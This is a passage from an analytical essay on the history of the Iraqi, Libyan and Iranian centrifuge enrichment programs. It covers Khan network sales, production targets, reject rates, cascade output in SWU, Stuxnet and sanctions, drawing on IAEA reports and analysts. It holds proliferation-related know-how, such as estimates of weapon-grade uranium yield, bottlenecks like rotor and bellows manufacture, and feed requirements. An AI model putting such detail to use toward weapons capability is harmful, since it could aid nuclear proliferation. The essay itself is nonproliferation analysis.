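In late 1988, after long debate, the program's leaders decided to build a centrifuge factory at Al Furat, south of Baghdad, although they had no tested prototype. Buying machines and materials early risked wasting money if the design changed, but waiting would give Western intelligence agencies more time to discover the program and block its purchases. They chose to buy at once, and their fear proved justified when export controls tightened and an embargo followed.

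The factory was to make 1,000 centrifuges a year at first and 4,000 later. Iraq's declared goal was a plant of only 1,000 machines, and its planners told the institute they wanted the extra capacity because they expected to reject many components. Their experience with the Beams machine had shown them what their workshops could do, so the forecast was an informed one, but nobody measured the actual reject rate because Al Furat never produced centrifuges in quantity. The production targets are also uncertain, since Iraq declared a capacity of 200 machines a year in 1991 and changed this to 1,000 and then 4,000 only in 1996.

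A program can compensate for missing know-how by building extra centrifuges and discarding the defective ones. In one projection, Albright assumed that Iraq would discard between half and three-quarters of its centrifuges, so a factory making 1,000 a year would yield between 250 and 500 good ones. If a centrifuge needs a hundred independent steps, as in the illustration, that yield requires a workshop to get each step right about 99 times in 100. If Iraq's workshops had managed only 95 in 100, a factory making 4,000 centrifuges a year would have yielded about two dozen good ones. This approach works only for makers who are already nearly competent, and Iraq's workshops had not yet shown that they were.

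Construction fell behind for reasons that had little to do with centrifuges. Iraq's own builders had no experience of clean rooms, so the program hired German and British contractors in the autumn of 1989. It could not tell the Germans what their building was for, so it kept its centrifuge specialists away from them and described only the rooms it needed. Its engineers were still learning and kept changing the plans. In early 1990 they enlarged the test cascade from 36 machines to 120, which forced them to shrink other rooms. Both buildings were due by the end of 1990, and neither was close to ready. To save time, the program set up its test stands in an existing building at Rashdiya and began a new hall there for the cascade.

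Meanwhile, the program's leaders were pursuing a more advanced centrifuge before they could make the simpler one. In the autumn of 1989 Schaab sold them drawings of a much longer supercritical centrifuge for 100,000 marks, and Stemmler took a fifth of the money. The program then enlarged the doors and raised the roof of the planned cascade hall at Rashdiya so that such machines would fit. Iraqi officials told the IAEA in 1997 that this work had been a spare-time activity and all the resources had gone to the simpler machine. They had an interest in saying so, though no evidence has emerged that Iraq built a supercritical machine.

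### How close Iraq came

The institute's case study claims that, without the invasion of Kuwait, Iraq would probably have had centrifuge plants by the mid-1990s that could produce enough weapon-grade uranium for several nuclear weapons a year. Albright's earlier projection is more cautious. He assumed that Iraq could have run a cascade of 120 machines by early 1993, about 1,100 machines by 1996 and 2,500 by early 1997. He estimated that they would have produced about 10 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium in 1995 and 45 in 1997. At 15 kilograms per weapon, Iraq would not have produced enough for several weapons a year until 1997. He called the results uncertain, and they also assume that each machine would have performed better than the test machine ever did.

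Obeidi, the head of the centrifuge program, was more sceptical. Iraq had officially planned to have its 1,000 machines running in 1994, but Albright reports that Obeidi told him this was unlikely before 1997 or 1998. Albright objected that the Iraqis produced no documents to support their pessimism, and that they were receiving a lot of equipment and advice just before the war and had new supply routes through the Far East. These are reasonable objections to a witness with a motive to look harmless. But Albright's own projection does not reach 1,000 machines until 1996, so the two men were only a year or two apart. They disagreed mainly over whether Iraq could have moved from a hand-built machine to mass production without a long halt, and Iraq's centrifuge work provides no evidence on that question.

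Jaffar's electromagnetic program is the nearest comparison. Its technology was simpler, it had begun five years earlier, and it had already reached the industrial plant stage. Albright found from its monthly reports for 1990 that the plant's first eight large separators had produced only about 5 per cent of their design output in their best month. The smaller research machines, then in their third year, ran at their design settings only about 15 per cent of the time. The causes included unreliable components and poor manufacture. Since Iraq's engineers had this much trouble with large, stationary equipment, they would probably also have struggled to go from one centrifuge to a thousand.

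Iraqi officials told the IAEA that the organisation behind the electromagnetic program had avoided foreign help because the risk of discovery outweighed the technical benefit. Obeidi's centrifuge group took as much help as it could get and brought a test machine close to its expected output within three and a half years. This difference is the best evidence in the Iraqi record that hired experts save time. However, it applies only to the laboratory stage, and the electromagnetic program had also separated uranium in the laboratory, in January 1986, before its troubles with the plant began.

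Lack of know-how delayed the program most visibly between the order for steel rotors, around the end of 1988, and the arrival of Schaab's first tubes in January 1990, and even that delay was partly due to an unsuitable machine. Export controls caused more delay. They kept Iraq from getting all the parts for its planned batch of fifty test centrifuges, and a dispute over a German licence for one component held up an automatic winding machine for carbon-fibre rotors for months. After August 1990 the embargo stopped most deliveries. The Iraqis took their test stands apart and hid them at the end of the year, and the bombing began a few weeks later.

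The winding machine would have shown whether the program could make its own rotors. A Swiss company had built it with Schaab's advice, and the contract included training for Iraqi staff and a first run of fifty rotors. Schaab expected to spend up to a month in Iraq programming it. When the embargo blocked the direct route, the Iraqis had the machine sent through Singapore to Jordan, where it got stuck. Schaab and the Iraqis both said the training never took place. In 1995 inspectors found the machine in a warehouse in Amman.

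## Libya, 1997 to 2003, from a program handed over for inspection

Iraq's engineers had expert advisers but few finished parts, whereas Libya tried to buy a whole enrichment plant, including the pipes. Libya also left unusually good physical evidence because it gave the program up. It publicly renounced nuclear weapons on 19 December 2003. The IAEA (2004) told its member states the next month that inspectors had listed and sealed the sensitive equipment, and by early March 2004 the centrifuges and their parts were in the United States. The inspectors could count what Libya had bought, see which boxes its engineers had opened and test surfaces for traces of uranium.

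The written record is much thinner. Libya's first account was a four-page timeline, and its officials said they had lost many files in repeated reorganisations. The timeline also left out roughly the first decade of Libya's dealings with Khan, as the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* points out. Libya filled in the gap only after members of Khan's network had talked to the inspectors.

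The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008) summarizes the whole inquiry and uses two grades for Libya's statements. A statement was "consistent" if it matched everything the inspectors knew, and "not inconsistent" if they had too little information to confirm it but nothing credible against it. The report grades Libya's account of its largest purchase "consistent" and its account of the 1980s "not inconsistent".

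### What Khan's network sold

Khan got his designs in the Netherlands. In the early 1970s he worked for a contractor to Urenco's Dutch partner, and in 1974 he gained access to classified documents for centrifuges with an estimated output of 2 to 5 SWU a year, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*. He took this knowledge to Pakistan's enrichment program and later sold it abroad through a network of businessmen and workshops. The network offered two machines: the P-1, which has an aluminium rotor, and the P-2, which has a maraging steel rotor that can spin faster. Inspectors called Libya's versions the L-1 and the L-2. By 1997 the designs were more than twenty years old, and Urenco had moved on to better machines.

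Khan may have left Europe with gaps in his designs, but the set that reached Libya looked complete. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (May 2004) describes two compact disks that Libya handed over. One held a full set of L-1 drawings with manuals for assembly and testing, and the other held similar data for the L-2. A second IAEA report of the same title (August 2004) adds that the drawings resembled early European designs. The inspectors had not finished evaluating them, but Libya does not seem to have failed because it lacked documents. By 2003 anyone who had the files could copy them easily, which the IAEA said in 2008 was a concern.

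Libya took a long time to become a serious customer. In January 1984 Khan described the technology to a senior Libyan official, explained what resources it would take and offered to sell it. The official thought it too demanding for Libya's industry and staff, and Libya declined. A second round of talks, between 1989 and 1991, produced an agreement and some L-1 documents and components. Libya set up a committee to study the drawings, but the United Nations imposed an embargo in 1992, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai. Libyan officials told the inspectors that the information had not been worth what they paid for it.

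In 1995 Libya decided to revive the program and went back to Khan. At a meeting in Istanbul in 1997, Libya's buyers told Khan and his associate Tahir that they would pay whatever a centrifuge program cost, The Washington Times (2004) reported. Libya eventually ordered 10,000 L-2 machines, along with feed stations, vacuum equipment, piping and drives. In the Libyan part of Braut-Hegghammer and Perkovich's *To Join or Not to Join the Nuclear Club* (2013), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer describes the order as essentially a turnkey plant and, citing a book by Albright, puts its price between $100 million and $200 million. Even at 2 SWU a year each, 10,000 machines could produce about 100 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium annually.

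The package also included training courses, uranium hexafluoride, a workshop full of precision machine tools and, in late 2001 or early 2002, documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon. The network made little of this itself. The IAEA found that the centrifuge know-how came from one source, while intermediaries outsourced the manufacturing and shipping to firms in other countries. The agency lists thirteen countries through which components and equipment came, including Malaysia and Liechtenstein. Libya was therefore buying the products of other people's manufacturing skill. If everything had arrived and fitted together, it could have avoided the trouble that Iraq had with rotors, but it would still have had to learn to assemble and run the machines.

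### What arrived and what ran

Deliveries began in 1997 with 20 fully assembled L-1 centrifuges and most of the parts for 200 more. Libya could not build machines from the parts because they did not include the aluminium rotors or the magnets. Even with the assembled machines, its engineers took about three years to run a single L-1 successfully, which they had done by October 2000.

In late 2000 Libya began to install three test cascades, of 9, 19 and 64 machines. In April 2002, before any was complete, the government ordered the equipment moved to another site for security reasons. The IAEA's report of May 2004 mentions two successful high-speed tests between May and December 2002 but not the earlier success. Perhaps these were further tests at the new site, in which case, two years after its first success, the program was still testing whether a single machine could spin at high speed.

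Two sample L-2 machines arrived in September 2000. Libya then ordered 5,000 and later doubled the order, without testing either sample. Components started to arrive in large numbers in December 2002, but a year later Libya had received no rotating parts for the machines on order. In January 2004 IAEA inspectors found the L-2 components still in unopened boxes.

| | Bought or ordered | Arrived by the end of 2003 | Ran |
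|---|---|---|---|
| L-1 | 20 machines and parts for 200 more | The 20 machines; the parts, without rotors or magnets | Single machines, without uranium; no complete cascade |
| L-2 | 2 samples and 10,000 machines | The 2 samples; many components, none of them rotating parts | None |

Libya said it had never put uranium gas into a centrifuge. The first laboratory results seemed to contradict this, because they showed particles of enriched uranium on the floor of the L-1 test area, on centrifuge parts and on pieces of crashed rotors. But Libya had bought some of its equipment second-hand, and at least one L-1 casing had been in use in the supplier's country until 1987. In May 2005 Pakistan sent the IAEA some centrifuge components for comparison. After analysing them and taking more samples, the agency concluded that its findings were consistent with Libya's explanation that the contamination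 came from abroad. Libya ordered more than 10,000 centrifuges, but as far as anyone has established, none of them enriched uranium in Libya. The crashed rotors suggest that some of the mechanical tests went badly, though the IAEA does not say how many.

Libya would also have run short of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. It asked the network for about 20 tonnes and got about 2, enough for roughly 6 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium. It owned more than 1,500 tonnes of uranium as ore concentrate but could not convert this to hexafluoride. In 1984 it had ordered a modular conversion plant from a Japanese company, but the plant arrived without assembly or operating instructions and without the equipment for the last chemical step. The program's scientists asked for the missing equipment in 1995, but the government did not buy it. The modules sat in storage until 1998, when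 the Libyans began assembling them, and the plant never processed any uranium.

The machine shop that the network supplied in late 2001 was at Janzour, near Tripoli, next to a technical training centre. Libya meant it to support the centrifuge program, but the IAEA's 2008 report mentions no centrifuge parts made there.

The network's training had a similar gap. In Africa, Asia and Europe, foreign experts taught Libyans about power systems, welding, gas handling, quality control, heat treatment and computer-controlled machining. According to Libya, nobody gave them practical training in assembling or operating a centrifuge. Collins's laser builders could learn that kind of skill only from people who already had it. There is no evidence on whether the omission was deliberate. The network may have withheld the training because a customer who could run the plant alone would need the seller less,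 or it may have planned to provide it once the machines were ready.

### Scientists who stayed at home

The IAEA's reports describe equipment but contain little about the people who were supposed to use it. Braut-Hegghammer spent years in archives and interviewed scientists and officials from both Iraq and Libya. Her summary of the findings, *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016), describes a Libyan nuclear establishment in which scientists often did not come to work. Managers couldn't simply dismiss them, because Libya had too few scientists. It hired foreigners, many of them Egyptians. Some of the Egyptians went on strike during a conflict between Egypt and Libya in 1977 and apparently got better conditions.

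Telephones, photocopiers and expensive laboratory instruments broke, and nobody knew how to repair them. Technicians left other equipment in its packaging because they feared the unsteady electricity supply would ruin it. At the Soviet-built research reactor, the staff could not filter the cooling water properly, and sand clogged the pipes.

Braut-Hegghammer blames the program's failure on the way Muammar Gaddafi ruled. He dismantled most state institutions in the 1970s to keep power for himself, which left nobody able to plan a complicated project or check its progress. He knew nothing about nuclear science, and his scientists told him only what they chose to. Iraq had some of the same problems, but she thinks Libya's were worse.

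These stories fit the later record well, but the ones she dates come from the 1970s and 1980s, and none concerns the centrifuge work after 1997. The unopened L-2 boxes are weaker evidence of neglect than they look, since without rotating parts the engineers had nothing to assemble. Her 2013 paper also says that Libyans who had studied nuclear science in the United States and Britain came home to form a "small, but highly capable, group". There were too few of them for an operational program, and the regime had needed persuading to send them abroad at all. In the mid-1980s Libya also arranged a year's training in a foreign country for students of fluorine chemistry, which it needed for making uranium hexafluoride, but the four students who went stayed only three months.

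### Why Libya had no working cascade

In early October 2003 the United States, Britain, Germany and Italy arranged for the BBC China, a German-owned ship sailing from Dubai to Libya, to divert to the Italian port of Taranto. Officials there unloaded five containers labelled as used machine parts and found thousands of L-2 components from Malaysia. They missed another container, which reached Libya the following March, and Libya reported it. The seizure, the best-known event in the story, deprived Libya of parts and exposed its supplier. It cannot explain why the cascades were unfinished, because the engineers had packed them up eighteen months earlier. It didn't start the disarmament talks either, because Libya had raised the subject with American and British negotiators in March 2003.

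Incomplete delivery explains much more. Even a skilled engineer could not have built an L-2 without rotating parts. The network also failed to deliver a consignment of gas-handling equipment, and investigators came to suspect that it had sold missing components to another customer, according to OODA Loop, a security news site. The L-1 cascades needed 92 machines in total, but Libya had received only 20 complete ones. The IAEA later found L-1 rotor tubes in some of the network's other shipments, so Libya may have had a few more machines, but probably not enough to fill the largest cascade.

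The smallest cascade needed only nine centrifuges. Libya had enough complete machines for that, unless it had wrecked more than half of them in tests, and it had the manuals. Yet it worked on the cascades for well over a year without finishing even this one. That failure and the three years before the first successful test are the best evidence that Libya lacked absorptive capacity. An earlier effort also supports this conclusion. From the early 1980s until 1992, a European expert with relevant experience worked with Libyan technicians on centrifuges without producing a working machine. Iraq's engineers, with three German advisers who mostly came on short visits, had a centrifuge running on uranium within two years of getting the designs. The comparison is rough, because nobody has published much about what the expert in Libya knew or what Libya spent on his work, but a gap that large is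 hard to attribute to the expert alone.

A lack of commitment could also explain all this. Braut-Hegghammer's 2013 paper calls the program a hedge that Gaddafi kept going while he tried to make peace with the West. In 1997, the year Libya set out to buy a centrifuge plant, he also signalled that he would settle the dispute over the Lockerbie bombing, which had led to the sanctions. Peck, citing Braut-Hegghammer's book, reports that some officials saw the bomb as a "passive deterrent unable to yield positive results". Libya also said that it had never assessed the weapon documents it got from Khan, which surprised the IAEA, given how much the country was spending on enrichment.

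The evidence is against the most cynical version of this view, that Libya bought the centrifuges in order to trade them away. Libya did get something for them. Those who wanted to give up the program expected the economy to recover once sanctions ended, according to the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, and the chapter *They Will Laugh at Us* argues that a deal became possible only when Washington stopped seeking to overthrow Gaddafi. These are reasons to trade the centrifuges away in 2003, but they do not show why Libya bought them in 1997. A government that wanted only a bargaining chip had little need to order 10,000 machines, and it would have gained nothing by keeping them secret for years. Libya had also signalled as early as 1992, when it had no working centrifuge, that its weapons programs were negotiable. It later confirmed to the IAEA that its purpose from the mid-1980s had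 been nuclear weapons.

A hedge is more plausible, and it is compatible with the explanation that Libya's capacity was weak. Libya spent heavily on equipment but little on people. A leader who was unsure whether he wanted the bomb might well have done that, since he could order equipment quickly and cancel later, while training engineers takes years of steady support. But Gaddafi could also have been entirely serious and believed that money would be enough, and an inspector would have seen much the same outcome.

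### Three or four years from starting

Officials and scholars have never agreed on how close Libya came. When Libya announced its decision, an American official called the program "robust", but little more than a year later a US commission on intelligence called Libya the "court jester" among states seeking nuclear weapons. Braut-Hegghammer wrote in 2013 that the program was "rapidly approaching the operational stage", but in 2016 that it "never even got close" to a bomb. Both statements can be true if she meant the plant in the first and the weapon in the second.

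IAEA inspectors thought Libya was three to four years from starting the plant, according to her 2013 paper, which again cites Albright's book. In that time Libya would have had to get 10,000 sets of rotating parts and find people to run the machines. It would also have needed more than 20 tonnes of uranium a year, in gas form, even at the lowest output assumed above. Notes from the conference where she presented the paper record a view that Libya could have overcome several of its shortages of technology, know-how and staff relatively quickly, but she thought this would take several years and much more commitment from the regime. Libya stopped the program, so nobody can check either forecast.

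Early results can mislead, as Iraq's quick recovery from its failed rotor test of April 1990 shows. Libya had had its L-1 machines for longer and done less with them, so there is more reason to be pessimistic about its engineers. But the evidence is only 20 machines and an interrupted move, and the network was still shipping parts when the program ended. With a complete delivery and a few instructors who had run a cascade in Pakistan, Libya might have had a small plant by 2007 or 2008, or it might equally have had many crashed rotors and no working plant.

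The Libyan record contains little about manufacturing. Workshops abroad made the components, and the inspectors reported no attempt to make a modern rotor in Libya. The closest they found was a few unfinished maraging steel tubes from the early 1980s, with the same diameter as the L-2's. Libya said it had no information about where they came from.

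## Iran since 1987, from inspection reports

Iran's program provides more evidence than Libya's of how well its engineers could make centrifuges, because they made more than 20,000 and inspectors could count the ones in use for much of the period after 2003. Iran also had the time that Iraq and Libya lacked. It acquired its first centrifuge drawings in 1987, put uranium gas into a centrifuge in 1999, had nearly 3,000 machines running by late 2007 and began enriching uranium to 60 per cent in 2021.

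### What inspectors could count

Once the enrichment plant at Natanz, in central Iran, was running, the IAEA reported on it about every three months. Its inspectors counted the centrifuges Iran had installed and the ones it was feeding with uranium hexafluoride, and recorded how much gas went in, how much product came out and how enriched it was. These figures are a good measure of the plant's output but not of its workmanship. If a machine broke between two visits and Iran replaced it, the count stayed the same. The IAEA counted every machine in a cascade as fed when Iran was feeding that cascade, although it noted in 2011 that some might not be enriching. Outside analysts have to calculate the output per machine themselves and mostly have to guess why machines failed.

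No inspector saw Iran's centrifuge work before 2003, so its history rests mainly on Iran's later admissions. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), Iran first claimed that it had started in 1997, worked from open literature and never tested a machine with uranium. The agency's centrifuge experts did not believe that anyone could have reached the level they saw at Natanz this way. In August 2003 Iran conceded that it had started in 1985 and received drawings in about 1987, and in October it admitted that it had tested machines with uranium. It had no detailed technical reports of those tests, so the man who had run the research from 1992 to 2001 showed the inspectors his personal notebooks.

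Since 2021 the biggest gap in inspectors' knowledge has been in the workshops. In November of that year Radio Farda's *آژانس*, a Persian-language news report, said that Iran had for months withheld the recordings from the IAEA's cameras. A senior diplomat said that the agency could not tell whether a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts was operating. According to Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025), the IAEA had admitted by May 2025 that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the program, meaning an unbroken record from which to work out what had happened between visits. The later counts therefore cover only the machines that Iran installed where inspectors could see them, and Iran may have made others.

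### Twelve years from drawings to uranium

Iran's atomic energy organisation began its centrifuge work in 1985 by searching the technical literature. In 1987 an intermediary from Khan's network offered it a dismantled centrifuge with drawings, plans for a complete plant, workshop equipment and materials for 2,000 machines. The list comes from a handwritten page that Iran showed to inspectors (IAEA 2006). In 2007 Iran told the IAEA that it had received only drawings, specifications and some components of two dismantled machines.

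Iranian engineers tested centrifuges in Tehran from 1988 but had little success for about nine years. Iran blamed the many crashes on poor-quality components, and said that nobody abroad had helped to assemble the machines or trained its staff. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004) adds that the network delivered parts for 500 centrifuges in two shipments in 1994 and 1996, and had to replace a batch of bad bellows in 1997. Bellows are flexible joints between the sections of a long rotor that let it bend as it passes through its resonances, and Iran was still having trouble with them twenty years later.

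Sources disagree about whether the first drawings were complete. *Beyond the IR-1* (Voûte and Lincy, 2021) describes them as incomplete and the mid-1990s set as fuller, but the second set appeared to the IAEA to be a duplicate. If Voûte and Lincy are right, missing documents caused some of the delay until the second delivery supplied them. If the IAEA is right, Iran had the drawings for years without being able to build a working machine.

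Iran's claim that it had no teachers is also open to doubt. Its officials met the network 13 times between 1994 and 1999, and some of their talks with the intermediary were about technical problems. Carrigan writes that Iran sent scientists and engineers to Pakistan and Russia for nuclear training, though she does not say that any of them studied centrifuges.

Low priority may have slowed Iran as much as lack of skill did. Hassan Rohani, who led Iran's nuclear negotiations, said Iran decided to push its nuclear work harder only in 1999 and 2000, according to a summary of his account by Kane, a Harvard researcher. Technical progress came at about the same time. By Iran's account, its workshops learned to make every component between 1997 and 2002. The engineers tested a machine with xenon, a harmless heavy gas, in 1998 and with uranium hexafluoride in 1999. By 2002 they were feeding up to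 19 machines and had enriched a little uranium to 1.2 per cent. Iran therefore had better parts, a decade of practice and stronger political support at almost the same time, and nobody outside Iran can say how much each contributed. Iraq had got that far in under two years, but with German advisers and European parts.

### The bare-hands story

Carrigan's story about technicians who assembled centrifuges without gloves comes from Gholam-Reza Aghazadeh, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, who told it on state television in April 2006. MEMRI's *Iranian Nuclear Energy Organization Head Reveals Details About Iran's Nuclear Project* quotes him, in translation, as saying that his experts had "no references or books we could consult" to find the cause.

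On 11 April, according to Iran Watch's *Aqazadeh* (2006), Aghazadeh had announced that Natanz had enriched uranium to 3.5 per cent "thanks to the efforts of its young talented experts". He described the puzzle during that week of celebration, and an account of Iranians solving it without foreign books suited the occasion. He dated it only to "the early stages of our work", and he did not say how many machines broke or how far the failure rate fell once the technicians wore gloves.

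Sweat could plausibly unbalance a rotor, but the Tehran workshop had balancing machines, which should reveal any smear already on a rotor when it is tested. If sweat caused the failures, either the technicians touched the rotors after testing, or the failures came before the workshop had the machines or could use them properly. Gloves also keep oil from fingerprints off the rotors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Engineering Considerations for Gas Centrifuges* explains that surfaces in contact with uranium hexafluoride must be free of grease, including this oil. Iran could therefore have been right to use gloves but partly wrong about why they helped, though grease in contact with uranium hexafluoride cannot explain crashes before 1999, when Iran's machines contained no uranium.

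The biggest difficulty is that less than three years earlier, Iran had given the IAEA a different explanation, that poor components caused the crashes. Both explanations can be true, because bad parts and bare-handed technicians can each cause imbalance, and fixing one problem would not end the failures. The network had to replace bellows, which independently supports Iran's 2003 explanation, since a supplier does not usually replace sound parts.

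The estimate that the delay was probably some weeks is Carrigan's, not Aghazadeh's. Even if the gloves problem delayed Iran by half a year, it would explain only about 4 per cent of the twelve years between the drawings and the first uranium test.

### Natanz before and after the suspension

Iran began building at Natanz in 2001. It planned a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges and a main plant for more than 50,000, although it had not yet run a cascade. Iraq had taken the same risk with its factory at Al Furat. Iran's engineers fed gas to the first machine in the pilot plant on 25 June 2003 and to a cascade of ten in August. By October they were finishing a cascade of 164.

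Iran's secret sites had become public in 2002, and under diplomatic pressure it agreed to suspend enrichment from November 2003. It fed no more gas to centrifuges at Natanz until February 2006, about 27 months later. Manufacturing resumed sooner. The Washington Times (2004) reported that Iran had broken the IAEA's seals in late June 2004 and started building centrifuges again. So Iran lost more than two years of experience in running cascades, but its workshops could use part of that time to practise and to build up a stock of machines.

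Iran appeared to restart quickly, feeding gas to a single machine by 11 February 2006, ten machines four days later and twenty within another week. It completed the cascade of 164 in March and announced its first 3.5 per cent uranium in April. But the Jerusalem Post's *Problems slow down Iran's nukes* cites a diplomat who had seen unconfirmed reports that up to half the machines in the cascade had failed.

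To get a firmer measure than diplomats' gossip, Shire and Albright (2007), in *Iran's Centrifuges*, compared the amount of gas Iran's cascades took with the most they could have taken. Aghazadeh had said that one cascade could take at most 70 grams an hour, which is about 150 kilograms in three months. Between August 2006 and February 2007 Iran had one cascade for six months and a second for about three, so together they could have taken about 450 kilograms. The IAEA's reports show that they took 100 kilograms, or 22 per cent of that amount.

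That figure does not distinguish broken machines from idle ones. Iran was negotiating with the European Union that summer and did not finish its second cascade until after it had rejected the offer, so the government may have told the engineers to go slowly. Contaminated gas was another possible cause. Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Efforts, Capabilities Still Murky* notes that contaminated uranium hexafluoride can corrode centrifuges, although an American official thought Iran's was clean enough by then. Shire and Albright concluded that the machines were working, perhaps with fewer problems than outsiders had supposed.

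Iran's progress over the next year supports them. The country had needed twelve years to get uranium into one centrifuge, but by November 2007 it had 18 cascades, or 2,952 machines, enriching uranium in the main plant. Two years later it had installed almost 9,000.

### What each IR-1 produced

To judge how good the centrifuges were, rather than just how many Iran had, anyone can calculate their average output from the quantities that the IAEA reports. Albright and Walrond (2011), in *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz*, found that in the year to August 2011 the plant used about 5,860 machines to produce about 150 kilograms a month of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.5 per cent. At the previous year's output per machine, 4,820 machines would have produced the same amount.

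At 150 kilograms a month, the plant makes 1,800 kilograms a year, of which about 1,217 is uranium and the rest fluorine. Iran expected to feed in ten kilograms of gas for each kilogram of product. At that ratio, the waste contains about 0.4 per cent uranium-235, and each kilogram of uranium in the product requires about 3.64 SWU. A year's production therefore requires about 4,430 SWU. That works out to 0.92 SWU per machine in the year to August 2010 and 0.76 in the year to August 2011, a fall of 18 per cent.

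The later figure may be too high. Iran fed in about 13 kilograms for each kilogram of product that year. If all the gas passed through the cascades normally, they separated it less thoroughly and the output was only about 0.67 SWU per machine. But some of the gas probably ended up in the tanks that operators empty a cascade into when its machines vibrate or break. The same method gives about 0.2 SWU a year for each machine installed in the pilot cascades of 2006 and early 2007. Albright and Walrond's own estimates are mostly 0.4 to 0.8 for 2008 and 0.5 to 0.65 for 2009, up to the autumn. Iran's engineers clearly improved for about four years and then stopped. Voûte and Lincy still put the IR-1's output at about 0.8 SWU a year in 2021.

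Iran claimed 2 to 3 SWU a year for the IR-1. Aghazadeh's televised remarks imply a similar target. He said that 48,000 centrifuges could supply 30 tons of enriched uranium. If he meant tons of uranium a year at 3.5 per cent, each machine would have to deliver about 2.3 SWU a year. The feed rate he gave for the pilot cascade, with a tenth of the feed coming out as product, works out to only 0.92 SWU per machine. On that reading, his plan for the full plant assumed machines with about two and a half times the output of the pilot machines, even when those ran perfectly. At 0.8 SWU each, 48,000 machines would produce about 10.5 tons a year.

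Poor workmanship can't account for the whole shortfall, because even a perfectly trained Iranian workforce would have been copying a bad centrifuge. Albright and Walrond describe Pakistan's P-1 as unreliable, and the Dutch machine it was based on also broke too often. The fair comparison would be with P-1s built by Khan's own engineers, but Pakistan has not published those machines' output.

### Stuxnet, sanctions and ordinary breakage

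In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 IR-1s at Natanz within a few months. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) suggested in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that a computer worm called Stuxnet might have wrecked them. The worm, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, attacked the devices that control the speed of electric motors. According to an Associated Press report in the Taipei Times (2010), sudden changes of speed can damage centrifuges beyond repair.

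Stuxnet is a good explanation for the sudden jump in losses, but the IR-1 also broke without it. PBS (2011) reported a failure rate of about 10 per cent a year and an estimate of some 2,000 broken machines since 2007, so about half of all the losses happened outside those few months. At that rate, a plant with 9,000 machines would lose 900 a year anyway, and the worm may have done roughly as much damage as an extra year of ordinary breakage. PBS also listed poor manufacture, poor assembly and a shortage of good Iranian-made parts as other possible causes.

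The plant's production did not fall either. In mid-2009 about 5,000 machines were enriching at a little over 0.5 SWU each a year, or roughly 2,600 SWU in total. In early 2010 fewer than 4,000 were enriching, but at about 0.9 SWU each, so the total was nearer 3,500. Albright and Walrond suggest that the worm hit a newer section of the plant whose cascades had been performing worse, so the average output per machine rose when they were out of action and fell again when Iran brought them back. Iran might have expanded faster without the attack, and its engineers must have spent months looking for a fault in the wrong place, but the IAEA's figures cannot show either loss.

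Stuxnet probably did not cause the low output of early 2009, because analysts think the worm reached Natanz only that summer. Albright and Walrond list four possible causes of the decline after 2010: problems in the newer cascades, machines that were nearly five years old, hidden damage from Stuxnet, and workshops that had still not mastered the design. They say the data are too general to decide between these causes.

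Sabotaged parts are harder still to detect. If a foreign intelligence service weakens a component before delivery, the machine fails as it would if the component were badly made, and inspectors record only that Iran has fewer machines. Iranian engineers who suspected sabotage would also have to test parts more carefully, which takes time even if nobody has tampered with them. Sabotage can therefore make a workforce look less skilled than it is, though officials can also blame sabotage to hide poor workmanship.

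Sanctions had a clearer effect. Experts close to the IAEA told Albright and Walrond that Iran was short of the maraging steel it needed for the IR-1's bellows, and that this shortage sharply limited how many machines it could make. Skill could not replace the missing steel, though a country with better metallurgists might have made its own, as Iran later did. Voûte and Lincy found several Iranian organisations producing maraging steel by 2021 and judged that sanctions had slowed the program, but less so as domestic industry improved.

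### The newer machines

The network also sold Iran drawings of the P-2 in about 1995. Iran told the IAEA that it did nothing with them until 2002 because it was short of professional staff, its management was changing and it was having trouble with the P-1. It then hired a private contractor in Tehran, who decided that Iran could not make the P-2's maraging steel rotor with bellows. He designed a shorter, subcritical rotor of carbon fibre instead, and made seven and tested them without uranium before the work ended in 2003.

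Iraq had turned from steel to carbon fibre for similar reasons. Iran's switch got around its lack of know-how and may also have improved the machine. The Institute for Science and International Security (2008), Albright's organisation, noted that carbon fibre rotors spin faster than steel ones, so a short one could match the P-2's output.

The IAEA was not satisfied with Iran's claim that it did no work on the P-2 between 1995 and 2002. Its inspectors found it hard to believe that a man who had first seen the drawings in early 2002 could have redesigned the rotor so soon. The start date affects how fast Iran seems to have learned. Iran took 19 years to get from P-1 drawings to its first complete cascade of 164 machines. If it started on the P-2 in 2002, it reached the same stage with the IR-2m, a descendant of the P-2, in nine years, despite the suspension. If it had been working in secret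 since 1995, it took about sixteen years, a much smaller improvement.

Voûte and Lincy's history of the machines gives these dates and claims:

| Type | First tests at Natanz | First large cascade there | Began production | Output claimed by Iran (SWU a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | 2003 | 164 machines, March 2006 | 2007 | 2–3 |
| IR-2m | 2009 | 164 machines, October 2011 | 2020 | 4–6 |
| IR-4 | 2009 | 164 machines, November 2013 | 2021 | 6 |
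| IR-6 | 2013 | 135 machines, June 2020 | 2021 | 10 |

Politics caused most of the long wait before production. Iran had installed six large cascades of IR-2m machines in the main plant by August 2013, but did not use them while it negotiated with the United States and other powers. The agreement they reached in 2015, which took effect in early 2016, let Iran test the newer types but not accumulate enriched uranium from them. Iran began to break those limits in 2019, after the United States left the agreement, and moved the machines into production within about two years.

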